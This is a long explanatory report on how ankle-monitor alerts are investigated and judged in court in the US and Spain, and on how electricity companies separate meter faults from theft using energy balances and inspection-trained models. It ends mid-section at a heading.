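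On 17 November 2025, a man wearing a court-ordered ankle monitor allegedly poured gasoline over a woman on a Chicago train and set her on fire. She survived. Prosecutors had asked a judge to detain him in an earlier assault case, but the judge released him on monitoring, according to WTTW News' *Cook County Chief Judge Launches Review After Man on Pretrial Release Charged*. Fox News reports that monitoring records list curfew and movement violations on 9 November and on several dates from 12 to 15 November, and that some of these produced "escalated alerts" for prolonged or serious breaches. He is also accused of violating his curfew on the day of the attack (Piekos, 2025, *Man accused of setting woman on fire on CTA Blue Line train*).

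These alerts were for absence, not tampering. If the records are right, the tag correctly detected his absence several times in nine days, and he remained free.

The Circuit Court of Cook County's pretrial division received an average of 8,500 alerts a week, according to the court's *Office of the Chief Judge Addresses Electronic Monitoring Procedures Following Recent Incident*. Under the rules at the time, staff reported major violations, such as removing a tag, to the prosecutor and the court within 72 hours, and lesser ones at the next court date. An unauthorised absence became a major violation only after 48 hours, so a man could break his curfew repeatedly without committing a major violation if he came home each night.

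The court says it had earlier passed escalated alerts to the state's attorney, the county's chief prosecutor, but paused this after her office raised concerns about their volume. The two offices have since disagreed publicly about monitoring. After the attack, the court considered sending her office the alerts again.

The court also reported that prosecutors had petitioned for sanctions or to revoke release over about half of the violations its officers sent to a judge between April and September 2025. Staff had already reviewed the alerts behind these violations. The court did not say how many of the other violations involved device faults, acceptable excuses or breaches too small to pursue.

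#### A lower threshold

In January 2026 the Circuit Court of Cook County cut the weekday threshold for a major violation from 48 hours' absence to three. In *Circuit Court Strengthens Electronic Monitoring Oversight and Response Protocols*, it also promised that major violations would return to court within 24 hours, including at weekends from 7 February. For weekend absences of three hours or more, the court was still gathering data and planned to discuss with other agencies what resources a 24-hour response would need. A prolonged absence on a weeknight should now reach a judge the next day. More people who were absent because they spent four hours in an emergency room will also be brought before a judge, and staff have less time to find out why they were away.

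In May 2026 the chief judge said Cook County's electronic monitoring programme could not find about 8% of its wearers. Chicago Contrarian's *300 Lost in Cook County's EM Program* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a television report's figure of 244 out of 3,048 people, although its headline gives 300. The piece treats all of them as having disappeared.

The court's definition is broader. Circuit Court of Cook County (2026) classes people as "AWOL" (absent without leave) if they stay out for three hours during curfew on any day of the week, or if their battery runs flat or their tag loses contact for another reason. The 8% may therefore include people who were at home but forgot to charge their tag, as well as people who let the battery die on purpose. The court says that low batteries are the most common kind of non-compliance, but the AWOL percentage does not separate accidental cases from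 deliberate ones.

The share had risen since January, and the court attributes this to the lower threshold, noting that its supplier recorded no matching increase in alarms. This is reasonable evidence that wearers did not suddenly start behaving worse, but it is not conclusive, because a two-hour absence and a two-day absence might each begin with one alarm.

The faster procedure has not always worked. Hecke reported from court records in *10x felon escapes from electronic monitoring* (July 2026) that a man had violated his conditions on six consecutive nights before anyone told a judge. He later disappeared for 11 days before authorities found him in the back yard of the governor's mansion. Whether the 24-hour promise covered all six nights depends on how long he was out each time.

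The dispute continued after the killing of a transit worker in October. In CBS News' *Cook County State's Attorney Eileen Burke says murder of CTA janitor proof* (2026), Burke calls the case the latest example of a broken system. Coalition to End Money Bond's *State's Attorney Burke Obscures the Facts to Attack Pretrial Release* (2026) accuses her of using the death to promote regressive policies. One killing can expose a bad procedure, but it cannot show how often alerts are right or whether a programme prevents crime overall.

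### Is a tamper alarm ever false?

Brad Drown, a retired probation and parole officer from New Hampshire, thinks officials cause such failures by doubting the equipment. In Corrections1's *False tamper alarms?*, he writes, "There is no such thing as a false tamper alarm." He cites the Syracuse and Colorado murders and says he would suspend or fire an officer who believed that vibrations from loud music could set off a tag.

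Drown argues that wearers who learn that officers excuse tamper alarms will test the limits, so officers and judges must never show doubt about an alarm. He also reasons that if an alarm can go off without tampering, the equipment is defective. A judge who finds that one alarm had an innocent cause must therefore, in his view, immediately stop using all electronic monitors.

"Never" is factually wrong. Massachusetts lists new installations and equipment changes as causes of its strap alert, and in Los Angeles a loose strap or a damaged case could trigger one. Even when the sensor correctly detects an open or loose strap, that doesn't show that the wearer's "nefarious behavior caused the alarm", as Drown says, because a technician may have opened the strap.

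His all-or-nothing rule about defective equipment is also unworkable, because every sensor makes some errors and a court that followed the rule would have to abandon tags after the first error. Courts can instead check whether other evidence supports the alert, such as the condition of the strap or the wearer's location at the time.

However, the 80% figure from Chicago and the 612,492 alerts from Massachusetts undermine Drown less than they seem to, because they cover every type of alert and he is writing about tamper alarms. Most strap alerts could still be real, but the figures make it unsafe to assume that a particular wearer's alert is.

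The deterrence argument is stronger if officers promise to inspect the device quickly after an alarm instead of presuming guilt. A wearer who has tampered with it must then expect someone at the door within hours, while a wearer with a cracked clip gets a new strap. If officers treat every alarm as proof of tampering, they treat both wearers the same, and people like Ross, who faced handcuffs although he had video of himself at home, have less reason to believe that obeying the rules will protect them.

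Drown is right that the officers in Syracuse should have taken the alerts seriously. A later review found that they took no action on most of them and otherwise only told Renz to "stop messing with the transmitter". They never inspected his tag, although the possibility that even one of the 46 tamper alerts was real was reason enough to do so.

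## What do courts accept as proof that an ankle monitor was tampered with?

An ankle monitor alert can lead to an arrest, revoked probation or a conviction for a new crime, and courts require more certainty for each than for the one before. The leading American rulings concern positions, speeds and alcohol readings rather than cut straps, but they show what judges want to know about the equipment. Two recent rulings from Madrid deal with alerts about the device itself.

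| Decision | Usual standard in the United States | When the wearer can respond |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest warrant | Probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe there was a violation | Usually only after the arrest |
| Revoking probation | Varies by state, often "more likely than not" | At a hearing, after notice of the evidence |
| Conviction | Beyond reasonable doubt | At a full criminal trial |

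### Arrest first, diagnosis later

In Boston 25 News' *Ankle bracelet breakdown*, a man on probation in Massachusetts says police arrested him over a broken ankle monitor. The state's monitoring centre phoned him at about nine in the evening because it was getting no signal. After he walked around outside and tried to charge the monitor, the staff concluded that it was broken and told him to get a new one from the probation office in the morning. An hour later police came to his home with a warrant, and he spent the night in jail.

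Massachusetts issued 136 arrest warrants for people on ankle monitors in March 2013 and 626 in October 2014, the peak month. With roughly 3,000 people on monitors, that is about one warrant for every five wearers. The probation department attributed the rise to a growing number of wearers, while critics blamed malfunctions. Growth alone would explain the whole increase only if the number of wearers had more than quadrupled in 19 months, and Boston 25 News doesn't give the number of wearers in 2013. Some warrants presumably concerned real violations, so the totals don't show how many people police arrested because of a device fault.

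Heidi Brieger, a judge in Lowell, estimated that at least five or six people who had not violated their probation had sat in jail until officers brought them to her courtroom. A manager from the monitoring programme blamed poor mobile coverage for some of the problems and said a tag using another network was coming. Brieger said she would not put people on monitoring until the state had fixed the problem. A handful of cases from one courtroom can't give an error rate, but they show that the state was jailing people before it knew why their tags had lost contact.

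The Massachusetts Probation Service (2019) says in a court brief that its own employees answer alerts around the clock, working with wearers, probation officers and courts. Some other jurisdictions use outside call centres. An employee who has just told a wearer that his tag is broken is well placed to stop a warrant, or at least to make sure the court hears about the call. Waiting until morning is also risky, as the five-day delay in Colorado showed, because a wearer who says he is at home may be lying. An officer who visits the same evening can check whether the wearer is at home with a dead tag or has left.

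### Revoking probation on the strength of a log

The leading Massachusetts ruling on revoking probation is the Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Thissell* (2010). John Thissell, who was on probation for offences arising from assaults on his wife, wore an ankle bracelet that communicated with a GPS phone he had to carry. On 7 September 2007 the monitoring centre lost the bracelet's signal, and an employee called him. He said he was at the beach and kept going in and out of the water. The employee told him not to submerge the bracelet, a warning he had received once before.

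The log shows the bracelet out of range at 1:59 p.m. and again at 3:06. At 3:43, an employee noted that it appeared to have stopped working because of the salt water. A warrant was issued the same day. A week later, the records showed Thissell inside the forbidden zones around his wife's home and workplace.

The only witness at the revocation hearing was the chief probation officer, who admitted that he was "not an expert". Thissell's lawyer objected that nobody had certified the records and that they were hearsay, statements by people who were not in court to be questioned. The judge revoked Thissell's probation, and the state's highest court agreed. Because a revocation hearing is not a criminal trial, a judge may rely on hearsay that is "substantially trustworthy". The court noted that staff had made detailed records close to the time of the events, that GPS is widely accepted, and that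 the defence had questioned the probation officer at length.

Thissell's admissions also supported the records. He had told the centre by phone that he was at the beach, and his lawyer conceded that Thissell had driven through the zone around his wife's workplace on the way to the supermarket. Without the phone call, the lost signal could just as well have come from a flat battery or a failed transmitter. The opinion mentions no technical examination of the bracelet. The ruling does not settle the much harder case of a wearer who denies having been in the water.

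The court also distinguished computer-generated data in a monitoring log from human statements. A computer records the time and position without human help, so the main concern is whether that process works. A note of what the wearer said can raise the hearsay problem because it records a human statement. The judges strongly recommended that an official responsible for the records certify copies in future hearings. Like the digital signature on a tachograph file, certification helps show that the data are genuine but does not show that they are accurate.

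In December 2010 the same court set aside a violation by a probationer living in a homeless shelter, where it was impossible to meet the equipment's technical requirements. Thissell could have complied by staying out of the sea, but in this case the court found no evidence of wilful non-compliance, according to Prison Legal News' *Homeless Probationer’s Violation for Failure to Comply with GPS Monitoring Reversed* (2011).

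### Is a possible innocent cause enough?

A wearer can usually offer an innocent explanation for an alert. The South Dakota Supreme Court's *State of South Dakota v. Neal J. Lemler* (2009) shows how a court may treat such an explanation. Lemler, a farmer on probation for drunk driving, had to wear a bracelet that measures alcohol vapour from the skin. The bracelet registered alcohol on three days in July 2007.

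The bracelet takes a reading about once an hour, or every half hour after a reading of at least 0.02%. The manufacturer confirms drinking only after three consecutive readings above that level, and only if the curve's rise and fall match how the body absorbs and eliminates alcohol. A spilled cleaning product should produce a sharp spike that fades quickly. Separate sensors check for tampering, removal and obstructions, such as paper pushed between the bracelet and the skin. The court described these sensors but did not have to decide how reliable they were, because the state accused Lemler of drinking, not of blocking the bracelet.

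Lemler blamed a graphite lubricant, engine starter fluid and fermented grain he had cleaned out of storage bins. Three witnesses who had been with him at various times on those days saw no sign of drinking. The state's expert, Jeff Hawthorne, had co-invented the bracelet and was the manufacturer's chief technology officer. He had tested both products, and when Lemler disputed the results, the company tested Lemler's brand of lubricant again. Hawthorne concluded that neither product explained the readings.

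To find a probation violation, South Dakota law required only that the trial judge be "reasonably satisfied" that Lemler had been drinking. The judge was, and the state Supreme Court upheld the finding. It treated Hawthorne's financial interest as something for the judge to consider, not as a reason to exclude his testimony. Even the defence expert, the physiologist Michael Hlastala, had called the bracelet "pretty good for probable cause", though he objected that its fuel cell also reacts to other alcohols and that contamination might sometimes produce a curve like a drinker's.

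The court gave this little weight because Hlastala had not testified that any such cause had affected Lemler's readings. But a footnote reports his opinion that the shape of Lemler's curve suggested contamination and that the alcohol levels were too low. Hlastala had evidently done more than list possible causes, though the judges were entitled to prefer Hawthorne's tests.

The manufacturer's error figure also deserved more scrutiny. Hawthorne cited a company study of 16 people over 30 days with a false positive rate of about 0.12%, but the opinion doesn't say what this is a percentage of. It can't be days of wear, because the study covered only 480 of those, and 0.12% of 480 is less than one. If the company counted individual readings, the figure doesn't directly show how often a sober wearer would be accused of drinking.

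Lemler could name specific products, which made his explanation testable, but the company that had accused him did the testing. A wearer with an intermittent strap alert would similarly depend on the manufacturer to test the tag, unless the defence could have its own expert examine it.

### Did this model work, and did this tag?

The reliability of tag data is a more pressing question in criminal trials. *Commonwealth vs. Matthew Davis*, decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court in 2021, concerned a man whom a jury had convicted of armed assault with intent to murder after somebody shot at a car at a Boston intersection. Police had asked whether anyone wearing a GPS tag had been nearby. Davis's tag placed him at the intersection at 10:27 a.m., about a minute before an emergency call reported the shooting. It also recorded him moving at ten miles per hour there, which prosecutors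 said matched a gunman running in a video too blurred to show his face.

BI, the tag's manufacturer, had tested its location data by leaving a tag still for six hours on a roof in Colorado, and found 98% of the recorded positions within 16 feet of the tag's true location. Davis objected that tall buildings in a city make positions less accurate. BI's witness agreed and gave the jury wider margins, starting at about 40 feet. The court held that the jury could hear the location data and decide how much weight to give them.

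The speed data were different because BI had never formally tested them. About ten employees at a time wore the company's tags and reported any odd speeds, but nobody compared the results with an independent measurement. The court ruled that the trial judge should have excluded the speed data. It reversed the convictions because the prosecutor had mentioned speed more than ten times in the closing argument. It did not acquit Davis, so prosecutors could try the case again.

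For tamper alerts, the most useful part of the ruling is its distinction between a technology, a model and a single device. Applied to a strap alert, it suggests three questions:

1. Is a broken circuit a sound way to detect an open strap?
2. Does this model detect one reliably?
3. Was this particular tag working on the day?

The first two concern what the court calls gatekeeper reliability, which a judge has to assess before a jury can hear the evidence. The third requires enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the device was probably working. If the defence objects on either level, the prosecution has to answer the objection.

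Passing the American standard's strap tests would help a manufacturer answer the second question, but only partly, because those tests set no limit on false alarms. Answering the third question requires the tag's service history (earlier alerts, battery changes and the date of the last strap replacement) and, ideally, the strap itself. An agency that discards a worn strap after replacing it loses evidence that might have cleared the wearer.

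The court allows prosecutors to support a new model by showing, with facts and data, that it uses the same method as an older one already found reliable. The official Massachusetts *Guide to Evidence* cites *Davis* for the rule that judges may accept an established method without proof, but adds that they may need a hearing on its continuing validity or on a new use. A product's use of satellite positioning doesn't by itself make its data acceptable in court. In 2024 the same court upheld a decision to exclude location history from an iPhone, which Ankney reports prosecutors had wanted to use to place the phone within 143 feet of a killing.

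### When the alert itself is the alleged crime

Article 468.3 of Spain's penal code makes it a specific offence to disable a monitoring device, disturb its normal operation, fail to carry it, or fail to take the steps required to keep it working. A man who deliberately lets his battery run down can therefore commit a crime even if he never approaches the woman he has to avoid.

Spain's monitoring centre for these cases, Cometa, uses a bracelet and a GPS unit that the man has to carry. If the two separate or the battery runs low, the centre phones him, and it raises an alarm if he doesn't answer or doesn't follow its instructions. In court, those calls can show whether he ignored a problem or tried to fix it.

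In *Auto nº 2306/2025*, Madrid's provincial court (Audiencia Provincial) upheld the provisional dismissal of a case over three alerts. A technician had found a fault in the device, which explained one of them, a "missed call" alert. The other two came when the man entered the moving exclusion zone around the protected woman, for less than a minute each time. The court concluded from both their statements that he had been at his workplace and that she had come closer, and it found nothing to corroborate a deliberate breach.

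Her lawyer argued that the courts judged each incident separately and never considered the pattern, and that a minute is long enough to kill somebody. That is a good reason for the centre to respond immediately to every alert, but a weaker reason to prosecute, because three alerts that each have an innocent explanation don't add up to a pattern of deliberate breaches.

The size of the zone also affects the strength of the evidence, because a given position error matters more in a smaller zone when deciding whether someone crossed its edge. Judges set the distance. Cometa's protocol recommends at least 500 metres, and the manufacturer advises no less than 350. Yet Europa Press' *¿Qué pasa con las pulseras antimaltrato?* (2026) reports that 1,415 of 5,817 open cases had shorter distances, including 25 below 100 metres.

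#### Twenty-four separations and no file

The Audiencia Provincial de Madrid's *Sentencia nº 502/2025* (2025) concerned one man's alerts between September and November 2022. Cometa reported at least 24 instances of his bracelet separating from its GPS unit, some lasting hours, as well as five flat batteries and nine entries into exclusion zones. On two days, a separation ended in the same minute as a flat battery alert, which suggests that one problem caused both and that counting them as two breaches would exaggerate his conduct. The times can't show whether he had neglected to charge the unit or its battery was failing.

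The testimony of Cometa's legal adviser could not help the trial court decide. He said he no longer had the file because of a data transfer between companies. He confirmed that the device had had several problems, including a battery change, and that the device had been replaced in February 2023. He could not say what staff had done about the zone entries, whether they had reached the man or whether he had cooperated. The woman said that Cometa had called her countless times, but the man had neither contacted her nor come into view during those months.

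The judge doubted that he had meant to breach the order and acquitted him in July 2024. The provincial court upheld the acquittal in June 2025. It found the judge's reasoning sound, but Spanish law also barred it from reassessing the evidence to convict him, and the woman's lawyer had not asked it to annul the judgment. The ruling is therefore weak support for the view that 24 separations can never prove intent. It does show that a prosecution can be seriously weakened when nobody can produce the notes on what happened after each alert.

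### How a change of contractor affected prosecutions

Spain's official gazette announced a new contract for the tracking service in November 2023 (BOE, *Anuncio de formalización de contratos*, 2023). The service passed from Telefónica to a joint venture of Vodafone and Securitas. During the transition, the new operator could not access data from the previous period. Spain's prosecutors wrote in their next annual report that this had led to "a large number of provisional dismissals or acquittals", according to Ara's *The new restraining order control bracelets will have a longer battery life* (2026).

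The report caused an outcry in September 2025, and prosecutors soon played the problem down. The Fiscalía General del Estado's *Aclaraciones de la Fiscalía sobre los dispositivos de control a agresores* (2025) says that the devices worked and victims were protected throughout. According to the note, courts could not get information for a limited period, but most of the affected cases were later resolved because provisional dismissals were reopened once the data returned. It adds that the cases concerned breaches of restraining orders, not the original violence, and that Cometa's report is not always the only evidence.

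Spain's equality ministry, which is responsible for the service, says the data were never lost. It says the contractor had temporary difficulty accessing them, which affected reports to the courts for several months until the end of 2024. The centre then sent the missing data to the courts.

The two accounts are compatible, but neither deals with the acquittals. A court can reopen a provisional dismissal when new evidence arrives, but an acquittal is normally final once the appeals are over. In July 2024, when the data were still inaccessible by the ministry's own dates, the Madrid judge acquitted the man with the 24 separations. If his file was restored later that year, it was too late for his trial, so it made little practical difference to his case whether the data were lost or temporarily inaccessible.

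Nobody has published a reliable count of such cases. "Most" means that courts may never have reopened some of them, and in January 2026 the equality minister, Ana Redondo, was still waiting for prosecutors and the judiciary's governing council to send the rulings. An inaccessible file could hurt either side, because it might have shown a man ignoring a dozen calls or a man following instructions while his battery failed.

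A later audit cast doubt on the assurance that the devices had worked throughout. Público's *El Tribunal de Cuentas alerta de "graves deficiencias" en el sistema* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Spain's Court of Auditors found multiple failures that had affected the devices' reliability and allowed men to approach women they had to avoid. According to Martínez Collado (2026), in *De fallos en la localización a dos meses para reparar dispositivos*, the auditors saw serious deficiencies during almost the whole contract, and repairs could take two months, during which a wearer could collect alerts from a defective device. Borraz (2026), in *El Tribunal de Cuentas detecta "graves deficiencias" en las pulseras antimaltrato*, writes that the auditors also found that the contractor had breached the specifications, and that they advised the ministry to put quality before savings.

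These findings give defence lawyers a reason to ask for every device's service history, and prosecutors a reason to have it ready, but the findings don't show that any particular alert was false.

#### The outage and the next contract

The prosecutors had also said that there were no incidents in 2025. Less than two months later, on 11 November, a technical failure disrupted calls to and from the system and the separate proximity alerts that the devices send by Bluetooth. The ministry activated its emergency protocol for protecting victims. Such an outage also weakens evidence from that day, because a man who seemed to ignore a call may never have received it. Prosecutors would need the system's fault log to tell whether he had.

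In March 2026 the ministry fined Vodafone 25,285 euros over the outage. El Español's *Cuentas pone en entredicho la gestión de Ana Redondo con pulseras antimaltrato* (2026) gives the contract's value as 42.6 million euros, so the fine was about 0.06% of it. A fine this small gives a contractor little financial reason to prevent the next failure. European prosecutors have since opened an investigation into suspected fraud with EU money for the bracelets, but it has no direct bearing on whether an alert was right.

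The government approved the tender for a new contract in January 2026. The contract runs for 36 months and costs 71 million euros, or up to 111 million with two one-year extensions. Ara reports that the new devices will have longer battery life and a SIM card that users cannot remove, and that the contractor must replace faulty devices within 24 hours. These changes should make some alerts easier to interpret, because a man can no longer cut the connection by taking out the card and a known fault has less time to keep producing alerts. A technician still has to examine each faulty device and record what was wrong with it, or the cause will remain unknown.

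The Spanish government told parliament in a written answer that it did not plan to replace working bracelets from the previous contract and would use the new ones for new cases and replacements (Gobierno de España, *Respuesta del Gobierno*, 2026). Courts will therefore see alerts from at least two generations of bracelets, and test results for one may not apply to the other.

Redondo has promised to use lessons from two investigations into the data gap to improve the new contract. The terms Ara describes cover the devices and their replacement, but not the transfer of old records. The ministry could test a transfer by asking the incoming contractor to produce complete files for a sample of pending cases, including call notes and repair records, while the outgoing contractor's system is still running.

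## How do electricity companies tell theft from a faulty meter?

Electricity companies usually can't tell theft from a fault until a technician has examined the meter and its wiring. They choose which meters to visit by checking their data for warnings from the meter, streets that receive more electricity than their meters record, and customers with unusual consumption. A failed component can cause any of these signs, and some companies count broken meters as successes when they report the results of their visits.

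### Flags from the meter

People who visited meters in person used to find much of the theft. Parshall cites figures from five British suppliers in 2013, when meter readers and meter operators supplied 47% of theft leads and data analysis only 8%. A smart meter sends its readings automatically, so nobody comes by regularly to notice a broken seal, and its sensors have to detect some of what a visitor would have seen. The table lists common flags, with examples of innocent causes.

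| Flag | What the meter detects | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Cover opened | A switch under the cover opens | Maintenance, or a broken latch |
| Magnetic field | A field strong enough to disturb the measurement | Nearby equipment with a strong magnet |
| Reversed current | Electricity flows from the home to the grid | Solar panels, or a sensor that an installer connected backwards |
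| Missing current | One wire carries no current, or less than it should | Failed current sensor, or a loose connection |
| Power loss | The supply to the meter stops | Power cut |

The company can explain some flags without a visit. A power cut also takes the neighbours' meters offline, a technician's job sheet can account for an open cover, and the company normally knows which customers have solar panels. Missing current is harder to explain because a failed sensor can look the same as a bypass in the remote readings.

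A meter may have been tampered with even if it raises no flag. *F-DETA*, a University of Illinois study by Badrinath Krishna, Lee and colleagues, cites security tests in which the tamper detection of various smart meters was ineffective.

E.DSO's *Tamper Detection*, a page by an association of European grid operators, explains how the Spanish distributor i-DE, part of the energy group Iberdrola, checks for fraud. Its meters log when their covers are open, and an algorithm analyses all these events to pick out possible frauds before i-DE requests an inspection. In 2024 the company recovered 802 MWh of unbilled electricity this way. That would supply about 230 households for a year, based on the estimate by Endesa (2025), another Spanish electricity company, that about 250,000 households use 867 million kWh a year.

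E.DSO doesn't describe the filter's rules. The filter could, for example, dismiss an opening that matches a technician's visit and keep one that comes just before a lasting drop in consumption. According to E.DSO, the system deters fraud, and inspections have fallen drastically since i-DE introduced it. But inspections would also fall if the filter dismissed too many events, including real thefts. i-DE could check for this by inspecting a random sample of the dismissed openings.

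### Adding up a neighbourhood

The energy balance can reveal missing electricity even if no meter raises a flag. To calculate it, the company installs its own meter at a transformer, or at the start of a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to a district:

unexplained energy = energy supplied − sum of customers' readings − technical losses

Technical losses are the energy that cables and transformers turn into heat.

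Suppose a transformer supplies 150 kWh in a day to five homes. Their meters record 24, 31, 6, 38 and 27 kWh, a total of 126. If the company estimates technical losses at 4%, or 6 kWh, then 18 kWh are unexplained (150 − 126 − 6).

A family holiday could explain the suspiciously low reading of 6 kWh at one home. The home that recorded 38 kWh may have used 56 and taken the other 18 through a connection ahead of the meter. Or the home that recorded 24 kWh may have used 42 and have a defective meter. Either explanation fits the total, so the company knows which transformer to visit but not which home.

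On a larger network, the company can trace the shortfall from the substation down to the smallest branch that still shows one. Where branches have no permanent meter, a technician can measure them with a portable one and skip any that balance. Someone then has to manually inspect the customers on the last branch. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues write that one or more of them "would be an attacker". They can conclude this only because they assume that every customer's meter either works correctly or is under attack.

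#### How small a gap can it find?

The company measures the supply and the customers' consumption, but it has to estimate the technical losses. Parshall cites a study that placed readings from 100 British smart meters on modelled networks. Loss estimates based on half-hourly readings were 9 to 24% too low, because losses rise with the square of the current and averaging hides the peaks. With losses of about 4%, the error can reach 1% of all the electricity supplied.

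For the transformer with five homes, a 1% error is 1.5 kWh a day, far less than the 18 kWh gap. On a feeder with 1,300 customers, about the average in British Columbia, the same percentage equals the consumption of 13 homes. A company can detect smaller losses by looking for a sudden change in the gap, since a constant error wouldn't cause one.

Errors in the estimate also distort national figures. Brazil's regulator reports that distributors lost 14.1% of the energy fed into their networks in 2023, 7.4% in technical losses and 6.7% in non-technical losses. It calculates the technical losses with a model of the network and treats the rest as non-technical. If the model underestimates the energy lost as heat in the cables, the regulator counts the difference as non-technical, along with theft, broken meters and billing errors.

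China's State Grid treats a monthly loss of 0 to 7% in one transformer's area as acceptable, according to a patent that Parshall cites. This loss includes technical losses, so the transformer in the example, with 24 of 150 kWh missing, would have a loss of 16%. State Grid also flags areas with a loss below zero, where the customers' meters record more than the transformer supplied. Theft alone can't cause this, since it lowers the customers' recorded total. A likelier cause is a defective meter or a home listed under the wrong transformer. That listing error also creates a false shortfall at the transformer that actually supplies the home.

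BC Hydro, the utility in British Columbia, built a system that uses 9,116 measuring points, about six per feeder, to compare the electricity entering its feeders with the amount recorded by customers' meters. Software ranked the gaps, and investigators went out to confirm theft. BC Hydro says its smart-meter programme cut theft by more than 80%. Theft had been falling since 2012, but these comparisons only came into use from 2015, so the meters and the earlier analysis of their data probably account for most of the reduction.

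Spanish distributors continuously track the balance of each transformer station, according to the *Informe al Ministerio para la Transición Ecológica y el Reto Demográfico* (2025) by CNMC, the country's energy and competition regulator. CNMC therefore no longer wants to require an annual inspection plan. It thinks distributors work more efficiently if they send staff to possible frauds as they detect them.

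The balance can't reveal a theft if another customer's meter records the stolen electricity. If one customer's reading is too low and a neighbour's is too high by the same amount, the total is correct and the neighbour pays for the stolen electricity.

### Comparing a customer with the past and with others

To trace a problem from a transformer to a particular customer, companies check whether each customer's readings look plausible. Coma-Puig and Carmona (2019), in *Bridging the Gap between Energy Consumption and Distribution through Non-Technical Loss Detection*, describe a system they built with Naturgy, a Spanish company that distributes electricity to about four million customers.

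The system compares each customer's consumption with their own past consumption, for example by dividing the total for the last six months by the total for the previous six. Another ratio compares the last three months with the same three months a year earlier, so that a normal seasonal fall in summer isn't mistaken for a sudden drop. Other companies use simple limits. Parshall reports that Light, the distributor in Rio de Janeiro, looks for a 20% fall in quarterly consumption, while a cooperative in Kentucky examines accounts that use less than 50% or more than 150% of what they used a year earlier. Honest customers can also cross these limits, for example when a child moves out or they get an electric car.

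If a customer has stolen electricity since the day they moved in, there is no record of their normal use to compare with. The system therefore also compares each customer with similar ones, both in how much electricity they use and in how their use varies over the year. This comparison can flag innocent people who live differently from their neighbours. Naturgy used to visit customers who had recorded no consumption for months, but it often found no fraud because it couldn't distinguish fraud from empty village houses and holiday flats.

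Neither comparison helps if the recorded consumption stays normal. A customer can pay for the household's usual electricity while running a cannabis plantation from an unmetered connection. Badrinath Krishna and colleagues put most of the world's electricity theft in this category and acknowledge that analysing the customer's readings can't reveal it. The theft still shows up in the energy balance, because the unmetered electricity passes through the transformer.

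#### Why a fault and a bypass can look the same

For example, a workshop might have a three-phase supply, with each phase carrying a third of the load. Recorded consumption falls by a third if the sensor on one phase fails or if somebody diverts that phase's current around the meter. In both cases the drop is sudden and lasts until someone repairs the installation, and the meter still records the same morning rise and lunch break.

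Other evidence may separate the two. A cover opened minutes before the drop suggests tampering, unless a technician was there. It would be hard to blame a faulty component if consumption returned to normal whenever an inspection was due. Many cases offer no such clue, and some methods aren't designed to find one. *Detection of non-technical losses in smart meter data*, for example, describes a way to find unusual consumption regardless of whether a defective meter or fraud caused it. This makes sense for a company that wants to stop losing money, because it has to visit the meter either way. For the customer, the cause can decide whether the visit ends with a new meter or an accusation, and the law determines who then has to prove what.

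### Learning from past inspections

Naturgy's system learns how to weigh all these signs from the results of earlier visits. For each customer technicians visited in a given month, it combines the consumption ratios with other data, such as where the meter is, what technicians found on earlier visits and how wealthy the town is. The software uses these examples to build a series of decision trees, each correcting errors made by the previous ones. The finished model gives every current customer a score. Naturgy then visits high-scoring customers, within limits such as the number of technicians in a region.

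Technicians record one of four results:

- **Fraud:** somebody tampered with the meter.
- **Incident:** the meter malfunctioned.
- **Correct:** the technician found no problem.
- **Unknown:** the technician couldn't check the installation, for instance because the customer refused.

The model treats fraud and incidents as the same positive result, since Naturgy loses energy in both cases. A high score therefore means the meter is probably recording too little, but doesn't show why. Naturgy could train a separate model for fraud, because its technicians note the cause. But if broken and bypassed meters produce the same readings, that model would need other data, such as the customer's history, to tell them apart.

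In *A Human-in-the-Loop Approach based on Explainability to Improve NTL Detection* (2020), Coma-Puig and Carmona later had the model predict how much energy a visit would recover, instead of giving a yes or no. This recovered more energy and, in their view, taught the model more reliable patterns. It also moved the system further from determining who is to blame, because a large loss from a dead meter now counts for more than a small theft.

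*Comprehensive Data-Driven Framework for Detecting and Classifying Non-Technical Distribution Losses* (Jene-Vinuesa, Aragues-Penalba and Sumper, 2024) describes a model that distinguishes two kinds of fraud, meter tampering and direct connection to the grid, but does not distinguish fraud from a faulty meter. The model uses the energy balance to reconstruct how a loss developed over time, then classifies the fraud from the loss's size, duration and other features. It reached an F1 score of 0.859 out of 1, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of real cases it finds. The model was trained on real historical cases, which makes the result more convincing than one from simulated theft.

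#### Why old inspections mislead new models

A model can learn only from inspected customers, and companies don't pick them at random. Naturgy had recorded more losses in the Madrid region than anywhere else, so its model gave customers there scores that were too high. The company also used to revisit people it had caught. This often worked, since some stole again, but it revealed little about new methods or new thieves.

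The problem can reinforce itself because each month's results become training data for later months. If technicians go mainly to Madrid because scores are high there, they find most of the new cases there, which can push Madrid's scores even higher. Theft in a region that nobody inspects is not recorded in the data.

*Is Big Data Sufficient for a Reliable Detection of Non-Technical Losses?* (2017) describes a milder form of this bias, called *covariate shift*, with a formula:

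P(s | x, y) = P(s | x)

Here x is what the company knows about a customer, y is whether there is a loss, and s is whether the company inspected the customer. The formula means that, among customers with the same data, those with a loss are no more likely to be inspected. If so, the company can partly correct the bias by giving more weight to the kinds of customers it rarely inspected. A tip-off breaks this condition, because a neighbour may know something that isn't in the company's data. Weighting also can't correct for kinds of customers that have never been inspected.

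Attempts to correct biases in the data have had mixed results. *On the Reduction of Biases in Big Data Sets* (2018) reports that reducing them, especially geographical ones, improved detection of anomalous customers. Coma-Puig and Carmona gave more weight to under-represented customers, but their results were inconclusive. They had more success with separate models for Madrid and the rest of Spain. They also had a specialist check which data influenced the predictions and adjust the model when a pattern looked like an artefact. They admit this is subjective, so two specialists might end up with different models.

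The specialist's judgement is especially important for data on wealth. Coma-Puig and Carmona included income so that, if people in poorer areas commit more fraud, the model can give priority to odd readings there. If they don't, or only seem to because of where inspectors used to go, honest people in poor towns will receive more visits. Endesa (2026) reports that small homes with a contracted capacity below 3 kW account for only 5% of fraud among its customers. Low capacity isn't the same as low income, but the figure is a reason to test whether poorer areas have more fraud before building that assumption into a model.

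Random inspections would provide the missing information, but many visits would find nothing. Naturgy accepts a similar trade-off on a smaller scale by running campaigns that may recover little energy but uncover cases in areas where it had none on record.

### Two detectors, step by step

Researchers outside the companies rarely have inspection results, so many take real readings, add simulated theft and check whether their method finds it. The two detectors below were tested this way. One checks a group of homes for coordinated false readings, and the other checks individual customers.

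#### A daily ratio for a group of homes

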